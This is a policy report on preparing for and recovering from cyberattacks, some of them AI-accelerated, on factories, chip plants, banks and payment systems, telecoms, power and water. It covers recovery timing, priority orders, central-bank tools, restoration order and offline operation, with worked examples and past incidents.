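Shrestha told Muncaster that his team took its time over recovery to make sure that the attackers couldn't strike again. The cost of that caution can be compared with its benefit. If another week of checks costs £108 million and a second attack would stop production for five weeks, the extra week pays for itself when it lowers the chance of a second stop by at least:

£108 million / (5 × £108 million) = 20 percentage points

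That is a demanding standard. It suggests that owners should make the most important checks and any that concern safety first, and leave the rest until the lines are running. Suppliers make the calculation harder because they don't fail at a steady rate, so nearly all of them may survive week four of a shutdown and many may fail in week six.

Governments can prepare most of their response before an attack. They can ask a large manufacturer for a current list of its suppliers that shows which ones depend on it for most of their sales. Such a list would have been useful in 2025, when one published count gave JLR about 700 British suppliers and another gave it nearly 1,000 direct suppliers. Governments can also agree with banks on what counts as proof that a supplier is losing money because of an attack.

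If AI-run attacks stop a dozen factories in the same week, the plants will compete for the same few engineers. Governments should send help first to the plant whose customers will run out of an essential product soonest, which could put a small maker of medical gases ahead of a carmaker. The largest plant shouldn't come first if its customers can buy the product elsewhere.

### Why chips are harder

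Chips start as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that goes through hundreds of steps before workers cut it into individual chips. This takes roughly three months for advanced chips. Few companies can make them, and TSMC, based in Taiwan, makes most of the world's most advanced ones. A customer can't simply send its design to another manufacturer, because each manufacturer's process is different. Moving a design to a new plant and testing the result can take a year or more.

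Chipmaking machines have few suppliers too. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Chip plants let suppliers connect to their machines remotely so that the suppliers' engineers can spot a fault in the data before it ruins a batch. An attacker who breaks into a supplier may find a path into many plants. If the plants all close those connections, they lose access to the engineers they would need to fix the machines.

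In August 2018, TSMC staff installed software on a new machine without first scanning for viruses, then connected the machine to the network. A variant of the WannaCry ransomware quickly spread from it to machines in several plants. TSMC cleaned 80% of the affected machines within two days and the rest on the third. It first estimated that the stoppage would reduce its revenue for the quarter by about 3%, or roughly $250 million, and later recorded a direct loss of around NT$2.6 billion ($85 million). The infection appears to have been accidental. A patch against WannaCry had been available for more than a year, but chip makers are slow to patch such machines because any change could affect the wafers.

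An attack on a supplier can do similar damage without touching a chip plant. In February 2023, ransomware hit MKS Instruments, an American company that makes vacuum, laser and power equipment for chipmaking machines. MKS expected to lose at least $200 million in sales that quarter. Applied Materials, one of the largest makers of those machines, then warned that a cyber incident at a supplier, almost certainly MKS, would cost it about $250 million in the following quarter. The two figures overlap and include some sales that were only delayed, so adding them would overstate the loss.

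There seems to be no public case from 2025 or 2026 in which a cyberattack stopped a large chip plant. TSMC disclosed in November 2026 that criminals had stolen data on its employees from a cloud provider, but investigators found no breach of TSMC's own systems (Greig, 2026, *TSMC confirms employee data breach tied to cloud service provider*). The FBI has listed chip makers among the targets of attackers who use ARTEX, without reporting a stoppage. The lack of stoppages may reflect good defences or luck. Planners still have to rely on accidents and older cases.

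### What a two-week stop would cost

Suppose that a plant starts 100,000 wafers in a 30-day month, takes 12 weeks to finish each one, and stops completely for 14 days. None of these numbers describes a particular plant. The missed starts are:

100,000 / 30 × 14 ≈ 47,000 wafers

The number of unfinished wafers inside the plant equals the rate at which it starts them times the number of days each one spends there:

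100,000 / 30 × 84 = 280,000 wafers

If all 280,000 unfinished wafers survive, the stop delays them by two weeks and the plant loses 47,000 wafers of output. If 5% of the unfinished wafers were spoiled, the plant would lose another 14,000. If all of them were ruined, the total loss would be 327,000, and customers would receive nothing for 14 weeks. Wafers in the middle of a step are the most likely to be ruined. Some others must reach the next step within hours because their surfaces react with air, while wafers in sealed boxes may wait for weeks without harm.

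The timing of the shortage depends on how far through production the spoiled wafers were. Deliveries stop as soon as the plant stops, then resume as the surviving wafers are finished. A wafer ruined near the start of production leaves a gap in deliveries almost three months later. Officials who declare the emergency over when the plant restarts would therefore miss part of the shortage.

If the plant could make 110,000 wafers a month, 10,000 more than usual, it would need almost five months to replace the 47,000 it lost. A plant already running at full capacity could never replace them.

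A real shutdown in October 2026 followed a similar pattern, when an explosion at Intel's Fab 28 in Israel killed two people and closed the plant for about two weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown, to cost $600 million* reports that Intel expects to lose about $600 million in revenue over two quarters, and Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* (2026) puts the fourth-quarter share at about $300 million. This was an accident, and an explosion can damage equipment that a virus would leave intact, but it confirms that a two-week stop can reduce deliveries for months.

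A quick disconnection therefore costs more at a chip plant than at a utility. The plant's own engineers should decide in advance which machines must finish their current step, which can pause, and how many hours each batch of wafers can wait. A government playbook might let staff close all remote connections immediately but leave the decision to shut down the whole plant to the plant manager.

Governments can also help the toolmakers' engineers reach the factories by preparing visas and export licences in advance. With remote access closed, engineers may have to fly in from the Netherlands, Japan or the United States with spare parts, and chipmaking equipment is subject to export controls.

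### Stockpiles, priority orders and the EU's crisis stage

Each of the main government tools deals with a different part of a shortage.

| Tool | What it does | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | Supplies customers while the plant is down | At once | Covers only the chips that somebody chose to store |
| US priority orders | Move chosen customers to the front of the queue | Soon for finished chips, months later for new wafers | Add no capacity and don't bind plants abroad |
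| EU crisis stage | Allows compulsory questions to companies, priority orders and joint purchasing | After EU governments vote to activate it | Can compel only some plants |
| NIST chipmaking profile | Helps companies find gaps in their security | Before an attack | Is voluntary and can't relieve a shortage |

Stockpiles are the only tool in the table that gets chips to customers immediately. Two weeks' supply would cover the stop in the example if no wafers were spoiled, and 14 weeks' supply would cover the worst case. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota asked suppliers to hold two to six months' supply of chips, and it kept its factories running longer than most rivals when chips became scarce in early 2021. Governments would struggle to copy this for the whole economy, because there are thousands of types of chip and many soon become obsolete. Stockpiling is more realistic for the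 simple, long-lived chips in medical devices and grid equipment, where one missing part can hold up an expensive machine.

The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government put a priority rating on an order. A company that receives a rated order must normally accept it and fill it before unrated ones. It also passes the rating on to its suppliers. There are two ratings, DO and DX, and DX orders come first. Congress has to renew the law's main powers periodically, so planners should check that they are in force.

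Priority orders redistribute output because the plant's machines are the limit, and a rating doesn't change how many wafers they can process. Suppose that customers want 100,000 wafers in a month and a damaged plant can supply 60,000. Hospitals, power companies and the armed forces need 15,000 of the total. Without ratings, the plant might give every customer 60% of its order:

| | Essential customers | Everyone else | Total |
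|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 15,000 | 85,000 | 100,000 |
| Equal shares | 9,000 | 51,000 | 60,000 |
| Priority orders | 15,000 | 45,000 | 60,000 |

Here the essential customers get everything they need, and the others get 53% of their orders instead of 60%. That is a good trade if the alternative is a hospital without working equipment, but the trade gets worse as the list of essential customers grows. If the government rated orders for 60,000 wafers, everyone else would get nothing, and if it rated all 100,000, the ratings would no longer give anyone priority.

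Giving some orders priority can hurt people who depend on the orders that are delayed. In December 2020, patients began to run short of Tepezza, a drug for an eye disease, because the contractor that filled its vials had to put government-rated orders for COVID-19 vaccines first. Few people would argue that the vaccines should have waited, but the officials who rated those orders probably didn't consider the effect on Tepezza patients.

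With chips, a rating may also come too late. An order for new wafers takes about 12 weeks to produce chips, unless the plant rushes them through, which slows the other wafers. A rating works sooner on finished chips or on unfinished wafers of the right design. Switching machines between products can also lower total output. To get more chips, the government has to help repair the damaged plant, or pay to expand another and wait years.

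The EU wrote similar powers into its Chips Act, which took effect in September 2023. The European Commission monitors supply with national governments. If a serious shortage threatens essential sectors, the Commission can propose a crisis stage, which EU governments must vote to activate. It can then require companies to answer questions about their production and stocks, buy chips on behalf of governments that ask it to, and issue priority orders. Those orders mainly bind plants that received a special EU status or accepted the obligation in return for public money. They don't bind the rest of the industry, including plants in Asia, so governments rely heavily on agreements between allies.

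The EU could have used the crisis stage in October 2025. The Dutch government had taken control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of cheap, basic chips, and China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory there. Carmakers soon warned of shortages, and Honda stopped a plant in Mexico. The EU apparently relied on diplomacy instead of activating the crisis stage. That was probably reasonable, since a priority order in Europe could not have released chips held in China. But because the stage was not activated, nobody knows how fast the procedure would work.

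To help prevent shutdowns, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft profile in February 2025 that adapts its general cybersecurity framework to chip plants and their equipment. Companies can compare their security with the outcomes the profile lists and decide what to fix first. The industry has also written narrower standards, including one for delivering machines free of malware, which addresses the mistake TSMC made in 2018. Governments that subsidise chip plants could make such checks a condition of funding.

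Priority orders also require officials to know which chips matter. A health ministry may know how many ventilators its hospitals own, but it is unlikely to know which chips they contain or who makes them. When the US Commerce Department asked companies about stocks and bottlenecks during the 2021 shortage, it gave them more than six weeks to reply. A government could now collect the part numbers of the chips in its most important equipment, along with which plants make them and how many weeks existing stocks would last.

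## How can banks and payments be kept working?

After an attack on one large bank, a central bank can keep most other payments moving by holding its payment system open later and lending to banks that run short of cash. These tools help little if the attackers have altered the records of who owns what. The attacked bank then has to rebuild its records from copies that the attackers couldn't reach. Either way, there is less time than in a factory shutdown, because a bank may need an expected payment by the evening, while a supplier may survive for weeks without its main customer's money.

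### How one bank's failure to pay spreads

Banks pay one another by moving money, called reserves, between accounts they hold at the central bank. In the United States, most large payments between banks go through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs. Banks count on money that arrives during the day to cover part of what they have to send.

If ransomware stops Bank A from sending payments, Fedwire still credits A's account when other banks pay it, even if A's staff can't see the money, so money builds up there. Bank B started the day with $20 billion in reserves, expected $30 billion from A and owes other banks $40 billion. Without A's payment, B can pay only half of what it owes, and the banks waiting for the other $20 billion are short in turn. A software bug at JPMorgan Chase caused similar delays at other banks in November 2026.

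Bank C still has enough cash, but its staff don't know who will run short next. If they delay C's payments until more money arrives, they protect C but make things worse for the banks it owes. Companies then start to miss payroll and bills even though they have money in their accounts.

Frightened customers may also withdraw their deposits. Even without a cyberattack, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023. According to *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020), an outage can weaken the usual reason to run on a bank, because being first in the queue doesn't help if the bank can't pay anyone. But customers may still withdraw money from the parts of the bank that work, or from other banks. If a bank has to sell bonds or loans cheaply to meet withdrawals, its shortage of cash turns into losses.

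### The New York Fed's "pre-mortem"

Eisenbach and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, called their study a pre-mortem because it examined a crippling attack before one happened. They took the actual Fedwire payments of 2018, about $2.8 trillion a day, removed every payment that one of the five most active banks had sent on a given day, and recalculated the other banks' reserves at the end of that day. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves fell far enough below their usual level.

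On average, only 6% of banks became impaired, but they held 38% of bank assets, excluding those of the attacked bank. The two figures differ so much because the largest banks mainly pay one another. An attacker who knew the most damaging date to hit a particular bank could cause about 38% more impairment than one who didn't.

When simulated banks could hold back payments to protect themselves, impairment rose by only about 1%, but the payments that healthy banks withheld nearly equaled a full day of US economic output. Counting only impaired banks would therefore miss much of the harm.

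The average shortfall grows faster as an outage continues, probably because more banks run short. It rises from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth, whereas adding $122 billion each day would give only $610 billion.

The result most relevant to AI-accelerated attacks is that if a supplier to several large and medium-sized banks went down and all its clients stopped making payments, banks holding 60% of assets would become impaired on average. A playbook would therefore need to cover several banks being impaired at once, not just one.

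These numbers describe a system in which nobody intervenes. An impaired bank in the study has unusually low reserves, but it might still be able to pay its debts or borrow. But the study left out many smaller institutions, so its estimate is probably too low. Banks' reserves and payment habits have also changed since 2018, so the 38% is a historical figure and not a forecast for 2026.

Two Federal Reserve economists, Antonis Kotidis and Stacey Schreft, studied a real attack that turned out milder. It lasted several days and hit a technology company that banks used to send payments. The company's clients sent less money over Fedwire, which left other banks short of funds. Those banks used their spare reserves or borrowed, some of them from the Federal Reserve, and the shortage did not spread further. The Federal Reserve also kept Fedwire open longer.

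More recent research looks at which companies create the danger. Baker and Lee (2026), in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, built an index from data on about 5,000 financial institutions and their suppliers:

system vulnerability = A × sum of (T × F) over all firms

A is the level of attacker activity, T is how weak a firm's defences are, and F is how much its failure would hurt the financial system. A supplier's F is the sum of the importance of the banks that depend on it. Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Apple were among the largest contributors, although none is a bank. Firms tend to spend too little on defence because other firms would bear part of the cost of a breach.

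A bank needs enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, as well as enough cash. In *CyRISK*, Eling, Haeusle and colleagues (2026) estimated that at its peak the extra capital shortfall from cyber risk was about a quarter as large as the shortfall that ordinary stress tests find. A few globally active banks accounted for most of the extra shortfall. They were not simply the largest or the most indebted banks, so regulators who rank banks by size alone could prepare for the wrong banks to fail.

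### How ICBC's American arm settled trades by hand

In November 2023, ransomware hit ICBC Financial Services, the New York brokerage of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China. The brokerage settled trades in US government bonds, exchanging the bonds for cash after the two sides had agreed a price. With its systems cut off, it reportedly had a messenger carry settlement details across Manhattan to its trading partners on a USB stick.

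Reuters reported that the brokerage temporarily owed BNY Mellon, the bank that handled its settlement, $9 billion, many times the brokerage's own capital. The brokerage's Chinese parent provided the money to repay the debt. The brokerage said it had cleared the government bond trades made on the day of the attack and the short-term bond-backed loans made the day after.

This workaround succeeded under favourable conditions. Only one firm was down, it had a very rich parent, and its staff still knew which trades they had to settle. If attackers disabled twenty brokerages through a shared supplier, BNY Mellon might face twenty such debts at once, and not every firm would have a parent able to pay.

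Working by hand is also very slow. Suppose 20 clerks each need four minutes to enter and check a payment. In an eight-hour day, they can send:

20 × 15 × 8 = 2,400 payments

If the bank normally sends 50,000 payments, that is less than 5%. Managers should therefore decide before an attack which payments to send. Payments that another institution needs by a fixed hour would come first, along with wages and benefits. A transfer between two accounts of the same investment fund can probably wait.

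### How FinCEN worked around its outage

In November 2026, intruders broke into the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity and large cash transactions. FinCEN doesn't move money, so it could take systems offline without stopping anyone's payments. The filing website stayed up. In *US agency tracking money laundering is latest casualty*, Markovic (2026) inferred from FinCEN's emergency order that the disruption affected the services for reporting who owns a company and one of the channels banks use to send reports.

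The order, dated 24 November, gave affected filers until 30 December to submit anything due from 18 November to 29 December. A report due on 18 November could therefore arrive 42 days late. Since banks normally have 30 days to report suspicious activity after detecting it, investigators might first hear of a suspicious transfer 72 days after the bank detected it.

FinCEN's telephone hotline for financial institutions kept working, and banks could use it in the most urgent cases to get suspicious activity information to law enforcement quickly, according to Otto (2026), in *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*. This is a good fallback as long as bank staff recognise which cases can't wait. In the long run, it matters more whether the intruders changed anything. A spokesperson told Greig that there was no evidence of a breach of the main databases, and that the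 FBI and CISA were helping to investigate.

### The first hour, day and week

In the first hour of an attack, the central bank has an advantage over most other responders because it can see payments stop. A useful trigger for action would be a large bank receiving payments for 30 minutes without sending any. An official would then call the bank on a known number. If the bank confirmed an attack, the central bank would ask other banks to hold payments to it and keep paying everyone else.

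The timing of the warning matters because money sent to the attacked bank gets stuck there. If the bank receives $10 billion an hour, warning the others after one hour leaves $10 billion stuck, compared with $60 billion after six hours. When other banks hold their payments, the attacked bank's customers don't get their money, but they could not have spent it anyway.

The attacked bank should also disconnect from its partners while it checks whether the intruder can reach them. Before disconnecting, it should tell the central bank which payments it has already sent. Otherwise staff may send some payments twice when they switch to manual work.

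On the first day, longer settlement hours give a bank time to repair its systems or send its most important payments by hand. In February 2025, a technical fault stopped the euro area's main payment system, T2, for much of a day, and the European Central Bank (ECB) delayed the close so that banks could clear the backlog. Extra hours are easy to grant, but they don't help a bank that will still be offline at midnight.

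Other banks may then need loans. The central bank normally asks for collateral, such as government bonds, which it can keep if the borrower doesn't repay. A bank that has never tested the process may lose hours moving bonds to the right account, so it should place some collateral there in advance.

Officials also need to watch the clearing systems that cancel out opposing payments. If one bank owes another $10 billion and is owed $9 billion, a clearing system lets them settle with one $1 billion payment. Without it, they would have to send $19 billion in total. Eisenbach and colleagues estimated that if banks had to replace such systems with Fedwire, the additional payments would average about three times their daily reserves.

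By the first week, the hardest decision may be when to reconnect the bank. Its partners will want proof that it is safe, and if 200 of them each send their own questionnaire, the bank's security staff will spend the week answering them. Regulators and banks could agree on one set of tests beforehand:

- an outside firm confirms that the intruder is gone and has no other way in
- the bank has replaced the passwords and keys that it uses to connect to others
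- its balances agree with a protected copy and with its partners' records
- small test payments arrive at the right accounts for the right amounts

The bank could then restart with a limit on payments and raise it each day. Partners would still make their own decisions, but one shared report should help them decide faster. The tests should not be so strict that a bank stays offline for weeks to remove a small remaining risk, because a long outage can also destroy the bank.

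### When the records are wrong

In the example of Banks A and B, the money still exists, but A has too much of it and B too little. The central bank can lend B $20 billion against good collateral, and B can repay the loan when A's payments arrive. Lending works because everyone still agrees on who owes what.

Suppose instead that an intruder has changed customers' balances at A. One customer's account shows $50,000, but the customer insists it should be $5,000 higher. Lending money to A wouldn't help it determine which figure is right. Payments on Fedwire are final, so if A makes payments based on false records, it can't simply reverse them. Eisenbach and colleagues expect that a bank in this position would stop making payments while it rebuilds its data.

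Banks can prepare by keeping copies of account data that nobody can alter from the bank's ordinary network. In the United States, an industry scheme called Sheltered Harbor sets a common format for copies that banks make every night, so that another institution can read the data if the bank can't recover.

Last night's copy may already be wrong, though. If an intruder began changing records 12 days ago, the bank has to restore a copy from before then and reapply every transaction since. At 2 million transactions a day, that is 24 million. If 0.1% of them don't match the other bank's records, staff have to check 24,000 by hand, which would take 100 people almost five days if each resolved 50 a day.

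The bank could meanwhile let customers withdraw a small daily amount based on the last balance it trusts. Some would take money that isn't theirs, and the bank would have to absorb or recover the loss. That loss may do less harm than leaving everyone without money for food and rent.

If many banks had corrupted records, the government might have to close all banks for a short time, known as a bank holiday. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest this as a way to gain time for repairs. But it would also keep people from their money at healthy banks and show the whole country that something is badly wrong, so it should be a last resort.

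### Who may give the orders?

The table lists the main powers in each place. The EU column describes countries that use the euro.

| Action | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the central bank's payment system open later | Federal Reserve | Bank of England | ECB with national central banks |
| Lend to solvent banks | Federal Reserve | Bank of England | National central banks; the ECB can restrict emergency loans |
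| Suspend a bank from that payment system | Federal Reserve | Bank of England | The central bank that holds its account |
| Set standards for protected copies | Bank regulators; Sheltered Harbor is voluntary | Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority | EU law requires separate backups |
| Close banks temporarily | The president; some federal and state officials for the banks they oversee | Treasury | National governments |
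| Coordinate the public statement | Treasury, with the regulators | Treasury, Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority | No single body; each authority speaks for itself |

Some emergency support needs a second authority's approval. The Federal Reserve can lend to an ordinary bank by itself, but it needs the Treasury secretary's approval for an emergency programme for firms such as brokerages. In Britain, the Treasury must approve emergency support that puts public money at risk. A playbook should also name deputies for these approvals. Private companies can also cut off an attacked bank under their contracts, often before any official has made a decision.

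Europe has the most authorities to coordinate. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in application since January 2025, requires EU financial firms to send a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. DORA is also the legal basis for the EU systemic cyber incident coordination framework (EU-SCICF), which three EU financial authorities announced in July 2024. EBA's *ESAs establish framework to strengthen coordination in case of systemic cyber incidents* (2024) describes a secretariat, a forum to develop and test the procedures, and a way to coordinate authorities during a crisis.

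Suppose an attack through a shared supplier stops banks in four countries. Each country's designated contact would alert the others, and the authorities would compare what they know and discuss which tools to use. This could prevent, for example, one country from reconnecting a bank while another tells its own banks not to connect to it. The framework only coordinates, so the central banks and governments in the table would still have to give the orders.

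It is hard to say how well this would work. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the whole financial system, recommended such a framework in 2021 after finding a gap in existing crisis plans. Its *Compliance report on sub-recommendation A(1)* (2025) rates the three authorities "largely compliant" as of December 2024. The rating covers their preparations, so it doesn't show how fast they could act. The authorities had also warned that developing the framework further would depend on resources.

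### How much should the public hear, and when?

Regulators and other banks need to hear of an attack at once, even if the first report could be a false alarm. Deciding when to tell the public is harder, because early news lets customers make other arrangements and slows down rumours but can also start a run on a bank that would have recovered by the next morning.

The law leaves some room to delay disclosure. US-listed companies must disclose a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. EU rules let a bank postpone market disclosure to protect financial stability if its regulator agrees. A bank run can happen well within four days, so these deadlines are a poor guide to when officials should speak.

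If customers can already see that payments have failed, officials gain little from silence. They should issue one statement within hours listing which services have stopped, which still work, and when the next update will come. They should not promise that all balances are correct until somebody has checked. If a bank has found an intruder but everything still works, waiting a day or two to announce it is easier to defend, provided customers don't need to protect themselves in the meantime.

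Officials could also name the banks that inspectors have found to be unaffected. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest certifying important banks in this way, because people may otherwise withdraw money from all of them. But customers of a bank that isn't on the list may assume it was affected, even if inspectors just haven't checked it yet. Officials should therefore publish the list together with an offer of central-bank loans, so that a healthy bank can pay customers who still withdraw their money.

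### What regulators did about frontier AI in 2026

Financial regulators reacted quickly after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's governor asked the company to brief the Financial Stability Board, a group of financial authorities from major economies, on weaknesses the model had found in the financial system's defences, and that the company agreed.

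On 15 May, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued a joint statement on frontier AI models, the most advanced ones available. They judged that these models could already do more than a skilled human hacker, faster and more cheaply. They told firms to fix flaws more quickly, replace systems that suppliers no longer support, check the software they get from others and consider automated defences. They also wanted boards to understand the risk well enough to pay for this work. The FCA's published text adds no new legal expectations and doesn't cover who would disconnect or reconnect a bank.

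The International Monetary Fund followed in June with *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026). The paper is concerned less with new kinds of attack than with many firms failing together because they use the same software or cloud provider. It recommends faster automated defence, better recovery plans, and dividing networks so that an intruder who gets into one part can't reach the rest. Dividing a network is expensive, but unlike patching, it can limit the damage from a flaw that nobody knows about yet.

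Adrian and colleagues also found that regulators are losing one way to judge the danger. Mythos Preview scored 100% on a standard test of hacking ability, so that test can't show how much better the next model is. Poorer countries have another problem, because their banks use much of the same software as banks in rich countries but often have fewer people to patch it.

Adrian and colleagues describe a US response that relies mostly on existing banking rules and guidance. Some financial firms also joined Project Glasswing to look for flaws. The Financial Stability Board's 2026 programme includes reviews of national cyber defences and new principles for resilience. Those reviews would be a good time to ask each country for the names and night-time phone numbers of the officials who can extend settlement hours, approve a loan and reconnect a bank.

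## How can telephones, power and water be kept running?

Operators can keep phones, power and water running through an attack if they can run essential equipment without outside connections and repair crews can talk without the public phone network. Governments can help with both before an attack. The emergency measures for banks all assume that electricity and phones work. Phones, power and water also depend on one another, so the order in which they come back affects how long everyone waits.

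### What to restore first

Mobile phone masts run on grid electricity and switch to batteries in a blackout, often for only a few hours. The crews who restart the grid may need those masts, because they have to talk to control rooms throughout the restart. Most power stations can't start without outside electricity for their pumps and fans. After a total blackout, engineers begin with the few plants that can start alone, use them to start others, and reconnect customers in small steps to keep supply and demand equal.

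Suppose attackers black out a region at 6 p.m. and disable the remote controls at 40 substations. Four crews must each visit ten of them. A visit takes one hour if the crew can phone the control room and two hours if it can't. The phone masts have four hours of battery, and the local water tower holds 12 hours' supply.

Phones work throughout: 10 × 1 = 10 hours

Phones fail after four hours: 4 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 16 hours

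| Time | Masts run out of battery | Generators keep the crews' masts running |
|---|---|---|
| 6 p.m. | Power fails | Power fails |
| 10 p.m. | 16 substations done; phones fail | 16 substations done |
| 4 a.m. | 28 substations done | All 40 done; power returns |
| 6 a.m. | Water tower runs dry | Pumps already working |
| 10 a.m. | Power returns | |

A few generators delivered before 10 p.m. would bring the power back six hours sooner and keep the taps running. Real grids come back area by area, and large grid companies often have their own radio or fibre networks, so many of them would do better than this. Still, in the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which investigators did not blame on hackers, many people lost mobile service within hours as batteries ran down.

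The example suggests this order:

1. control rooms and the masts or radios that repair crews use
2. power stations that can start alone, and the lines from them to other stations
3. water pumps, hospitals and telephone exchanges, starting with those whose reserves will run out soonest
4. everyone else

For the third group, planners can work out when a site needs power by subtracting its restart time from the time its reserve runs out. If the water tower will be empty at 6 a.m. and the pumps need two hours to restart, they need power by 4 a.m. A hospital with two days of generator fuel can wait longer, even though losing its power would be worse. It may not be able to wait as long if fuel deliveries have stopped, so somebody has to keep checking the reserves.

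### Destruction at Kyivstar, spying by Salt Typhoon

On the morning of 12 December 2023, hackers knocked out Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. The attack cut off all 24.3 million mobile customers and more than 1.1 million home internet users, according to Developing Telecoms. It also disrupted air-raid sirens, some banks, cash machines and shop payment terminals, according to The Record's *Ukraine telecom cyberattack one of 'highest-impact' hacks of the war*. The army said its troops were unaffected (via Gwara Media), presumably because they had other ways to communicate.

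Kyivstar restored home internet and voice calls before mobile data. By 15 December more than 95% of its masts in Ukrainian-held territory were working, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Kyivstar resumes intl voice roaming services, stabilizes communications in Kyiv*. Reuters' *Ukraine mobile operator Kyivstar says services being restored* (2023) reported that mobile internet was back across the country that day, but staff were still restoring text messages. The last service, full international roaming, returned on 19 December, a week after the attack (Economichna Pravda's *Kyivstar mobile operator restores 100% of services* (2023)).

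Ukrainian operators already had an arrangement that let customers use a rival's masts when their own network failed, but it could not handle the Kyivstar outage. According to Babel, Kyivstar's customers were cut off from rival networks on 13 December to prevent an overload. The two main rivals had roughly 27 million customers between them, so taking on all of Kyivstar's would have nearly doubled their load.

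Salt Typhoon, a group that the US government links to China, hacked American phone companies while customers' phones kept working normally. By December 2024, US officials had counted nine carriers among its victims. The hackers collected records of who called whom, listened to some calls and reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. In 2025, CISA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks* warned that Chinese state-backed hackers were targeting critical infrastructure worldwide.

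A trigger such as "a carrier's calls fail in three regions" would have started the response to the destructive attack on Kyivstar within minutes, but it would never have detected Salt Typhoon's spying. After a destructive attack, engineers need to rebuild quickly, and customers need another network. When a spy is in the network, customers need encrypted apps, and investigators may want to find all the intruder's ways in before closing any of them. Investigators also shouldn't plan that work over the carrier's own phones, because the intruder may be listening.

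However, hackers can use hidden access to destroy systems. Ukraine's security service later said the hackers had been inside Kyivstar since at least May 2023. A government that finds a hidden intruder in a phone network should therefore prepare for an outage while it investigates.

### Calling when the network is full or gone

Priority calling is the cheapest preparation. CISA runs one service for landlines and another for mobiles, and staff at utilities can apply. If a mast can carry 100 calls and 1,000 people are trying to make one, an engineer with priority gets the next free channel. Neither service helps if the network itself is down.

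Emergency roaming moves customers to a rival carrier's network, but it can fail in two ways even if the rival has enough capacity. The rival normally checks with the customer's own carrier before accepting a phone, and that check may fail if hackers have wiped the carrier's servers. Phones may also stay attached to masts that still transmit but can't complete a call. This happened in Canada in July 2022, when a faulty update took down the carrier Rogers and many customers couldn't reach 911 even though rival networks were working. A carrier's playbook should therefore specify who may switch off its masts so that phones look for another network, and how that person can do it if the main network is down. To save capacity, rivals could limit roaming to texts and voice calls, which use far less than video.

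Satellite phones and terminals don't need local masts, so they suit control rooms and repair crews. But they need power and a clear view of the sky, and hackers can attack them. About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems in Europe by attacking the satellite company Viasat. A German turbine maker lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, although they kept generating power. A control room is safer with two unrelated systems, such as a satellite terminal and its own radio.

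Responders have to know who is calling. AI tools can copy a voice from a short recording, and plant operators who obey a fake dispatcher could disconnect a healthy power line or reconnect a dangerous one. Calling back on a known number is usually a good check, but it is less reliable when intruders may control the phone company.

A printed list of one-time codes can be used to verify callers on any channel. The caller reads out code 17, the plant answers with the matching code, and both cross out the pair. An impostor has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a random six-digit code on a single try. Each organisation has to guard its list and replace it if somebody copies it. The codes prove only who is calling, so an engineer should still refuse an order that would damage equipment or injure someone.

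### Running without outside help

CISA launched a programme called CI Fortify in May 2026, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026), a notice to water utilities. It asks operators to plan for a conflict in which phone lines, the internet and suppliers are all unreliable and attackers already have some access to operational technology. Cybersecurity Dive reports that operators should be able to work in isolation "for weeks to months". The programme follows advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025), which sets a target of three months.

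An operator first works out which customers can't do without the service, such as hospitals or military bases, and how much they need. It then identifies the smallest set of machines that can supply that amount, lists every connection to them, and adds points where it can cut those connections. Prioritizing customers is harder for water utilities. Acting CISA director Nick Andersen noted that water systems, unlike energy utilities, aren't designed to supply one customer over another. A water utility may have to keep pressure up for the whole town to supply its hospital.

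A joint guide from July 2026, published by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), CISA and other agencies, shows how an invented electricity company could disconnect in stages:

1. stop staff at home from reaching the control systems
2. stop staff in the office from reaching them remotely
3. cut every link between the office and control networks
4. cut the less important links to other companies' control systems
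5. isolate the control systems completely

Each stage should have its own trigger, and the last should require the strongest evidence because people would then have to pass on by hand much of the information that computers normally exchange. The agencies recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because a test of one machine may not reveal what else it depends on. They also recommend keeping a paper copy of the plan.

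Isolation becomes riskier the longer it lasts. Software misses security updates, and staff carry files in on memory sticks that may be infected. The machine that scans those sticks may also be out of date. Outside experts can see less of what is happening, and isolated plants will all compete for the same fuel, chemicals and repair staff.

To recover without outside help, a plant needs its own copies of its settings and programs, and staff who have practised loading them. Some industrial software won't start until it has contacted the maker's licensing server, so it couldn't be restarted with the internet cut off. TechInformed reports that CISA has asked suppliers to identify such obstacles, including any in their contracts. Governments could go further and refuse to buy control software that can't start offline.

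After years of trying to remove a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon from American infrastructure, CISA expects some intruders to remain. The group had compromised some victims as early as 2019, and researchers still report finding it, according to The Record's *New CISA initiative aims for critical infrastructure to operate offline during cyberattacks*. The cybersecurity expert Matthew Hartman told the outlet that removing intruders is still the aim but "cannot be the lone strategy". Andersen denied that the programme targets any one country and said the growing speed of AI was another reason for it.

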